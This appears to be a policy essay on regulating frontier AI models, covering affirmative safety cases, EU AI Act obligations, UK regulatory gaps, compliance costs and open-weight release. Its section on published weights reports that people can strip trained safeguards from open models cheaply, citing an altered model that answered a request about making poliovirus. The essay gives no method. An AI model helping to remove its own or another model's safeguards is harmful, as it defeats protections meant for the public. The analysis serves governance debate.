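*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes that regulators set limits on certain risks and that developers show their activities stay within those limits, during development as well as after release. The evidence would come from the model's behaviour, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. Developers would also have to show good security, a healthy safety culture and the ability to respond to an emergency.

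This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong precautionary principle does, but requires the risk to be low rather than zero. Even a low risk is hard to prove. If the limit were a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the failure-free formula implies that a developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the limit was met. Developers would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the argument and its assumptions, and the regulator would need staff who could find the weak points. Even so, developers would have to write down their reasons before acting on them, and the regulator could refuse when those reasons were poor.

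### The European Union's duties

The EU has chosen duties without a licence. Its AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
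- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them promptly
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict it, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As in US car regulation, the developer releases the product on its own judgement and the regulator can intervene afterwards.

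The EU's approach deals better with change than a single approval would. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. Six months is still a long time in this field, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months.

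OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these procedures to models it has released, and to models that only its staff use if those models might get around human oversight. A computation threshold is easy to check, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call a similar US figure arbitrary, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

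### The UK's missing powers

The United Kingdom has a respected testing body but no law on the safety of the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps, three of which directly concern release: developers do not have to supply evidence of safety beforehand, the government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases.

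Filling only one of these gaps would not help much. If the government could demand evidence but not stop a release, a developer could hand over an alarming test result and release the model anyway. A government that could stop releases but had no right to evidence might not learn of a problem in time. The power to stop a model is also useless once copies are circulating, so an irreversible release needs the strongest evidence in advance.

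The committee notes that the UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Nothing guarantees that it will see a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute disagrees with its assessment. Among other measures, the committee suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

The committee also acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. The UK could plausibly order a company to stop serving British users, but it could not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against a British hospital.

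### Cost, delay and concentration of power

Any of these schemes would cost money, and a fixed cost falls hardest on small companies. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to develop and 50% to the cost of one that took $10 million. The usual response is to regulate only the most advanced models, whose developers can afford it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* took this position in December 2026, calling for mandatory government testing of such models before release. Microsoft can bear the cost more easily than most of its competitors, so its support does not show that the cost is reasonable. But a high threshold would exempt most small developers, at least until their models reached it.

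Delay is a more serious objection, because a capable model also helps defenders, doctors and scientists. In August, OpenAI announced that, as a precaution, it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when the run would resume.

Giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did, removes part of this disadvantage, because they can repair flaws before potential attackers get a similar tool. The head start lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If that will happen in three months, a year's delay by one company provides about three months of protection, and for the other nine months everyone else goes without that company's model for no added protection. This is a reason to apply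 the same rules to all leading developers at once, and to use the time to fix vulnerable systems.

The last objection is that restricting access gives a few organisations too much power. Anthropic decides which laboratories and security companies get the more permissive version of its model, and a competitor or critic may not want to depend on that decision. A government could abuse the same power. The June order shut out users worldwide within three days of release because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

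Clear criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would all reduce this danger. Anthropic itself has called for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer. Leaving the companies to regulate themselves would let them keep the power they already have. In October the White House and leading AI companies announced a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing these models unanswered. A voluntary agreement takes little time and money to set up, but a company can leave when the agreement becomes inconvenient.

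### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can then no longer expand access in stages. Anthropic's classifiers, user checks, monitoring and ability to suspend a model all depend on the model running on computers that Anthropic or its business partners control, so none of them would apply to a copy on somebody else's machine.

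People who have a model's weights can also remove the safeguards that developers trained into it. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that they can do so with far less money and skill than they would need to train a new model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* says this sometimes takes only minutes. It describes how a researcher asked one such altered model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer does not prove that the method would work, but it shows that the model no longer refused the request.

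The article argues that reviewing open models before release is worthwhile, although some people conclude that it is pointless because attackers will use an altered version. A practical reason to agree with the article is that reviewers can also remove the safeguards and test what the model can do without them. If the model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon even then, the result still applies after release. A developer could use this kind of claim about capability to support its decision to release the model, but not a claim that depends on monitoring or a user agreement.

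The reviewers would also have to think further ahead than for a model the developer can withdraw, because in a few years someone might combine the published weights with better tools or train them on new data. A pilot is most valuable before a decision that can't be undone, so the developer could first offer the model over the internet and publish the weights only after several months of watching how people used and attacked it.

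NTIA notes that open weights bring in researchers with less money, spread control of the market beyond a few large companies, and let people use a model without sharing their data. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that restricting open weights could slow safety research and push talent to more permissive countries. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. A hospital that has tested one on its own patients need not worry that the supplier will alter it without notice, although the hospital still has to watch for changes in its patients.

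The benefits of openness may well outweigh the risks for most models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, with each release's tier based on the developer's risk assessment and evidence of safety. It finds no commonly adopted standard for choosing a tier. Access is also hard to limit under intermediate tiers that involve sharing the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

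A single country can do little about model weights that developers publish abroad. The Commons committee points out that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.
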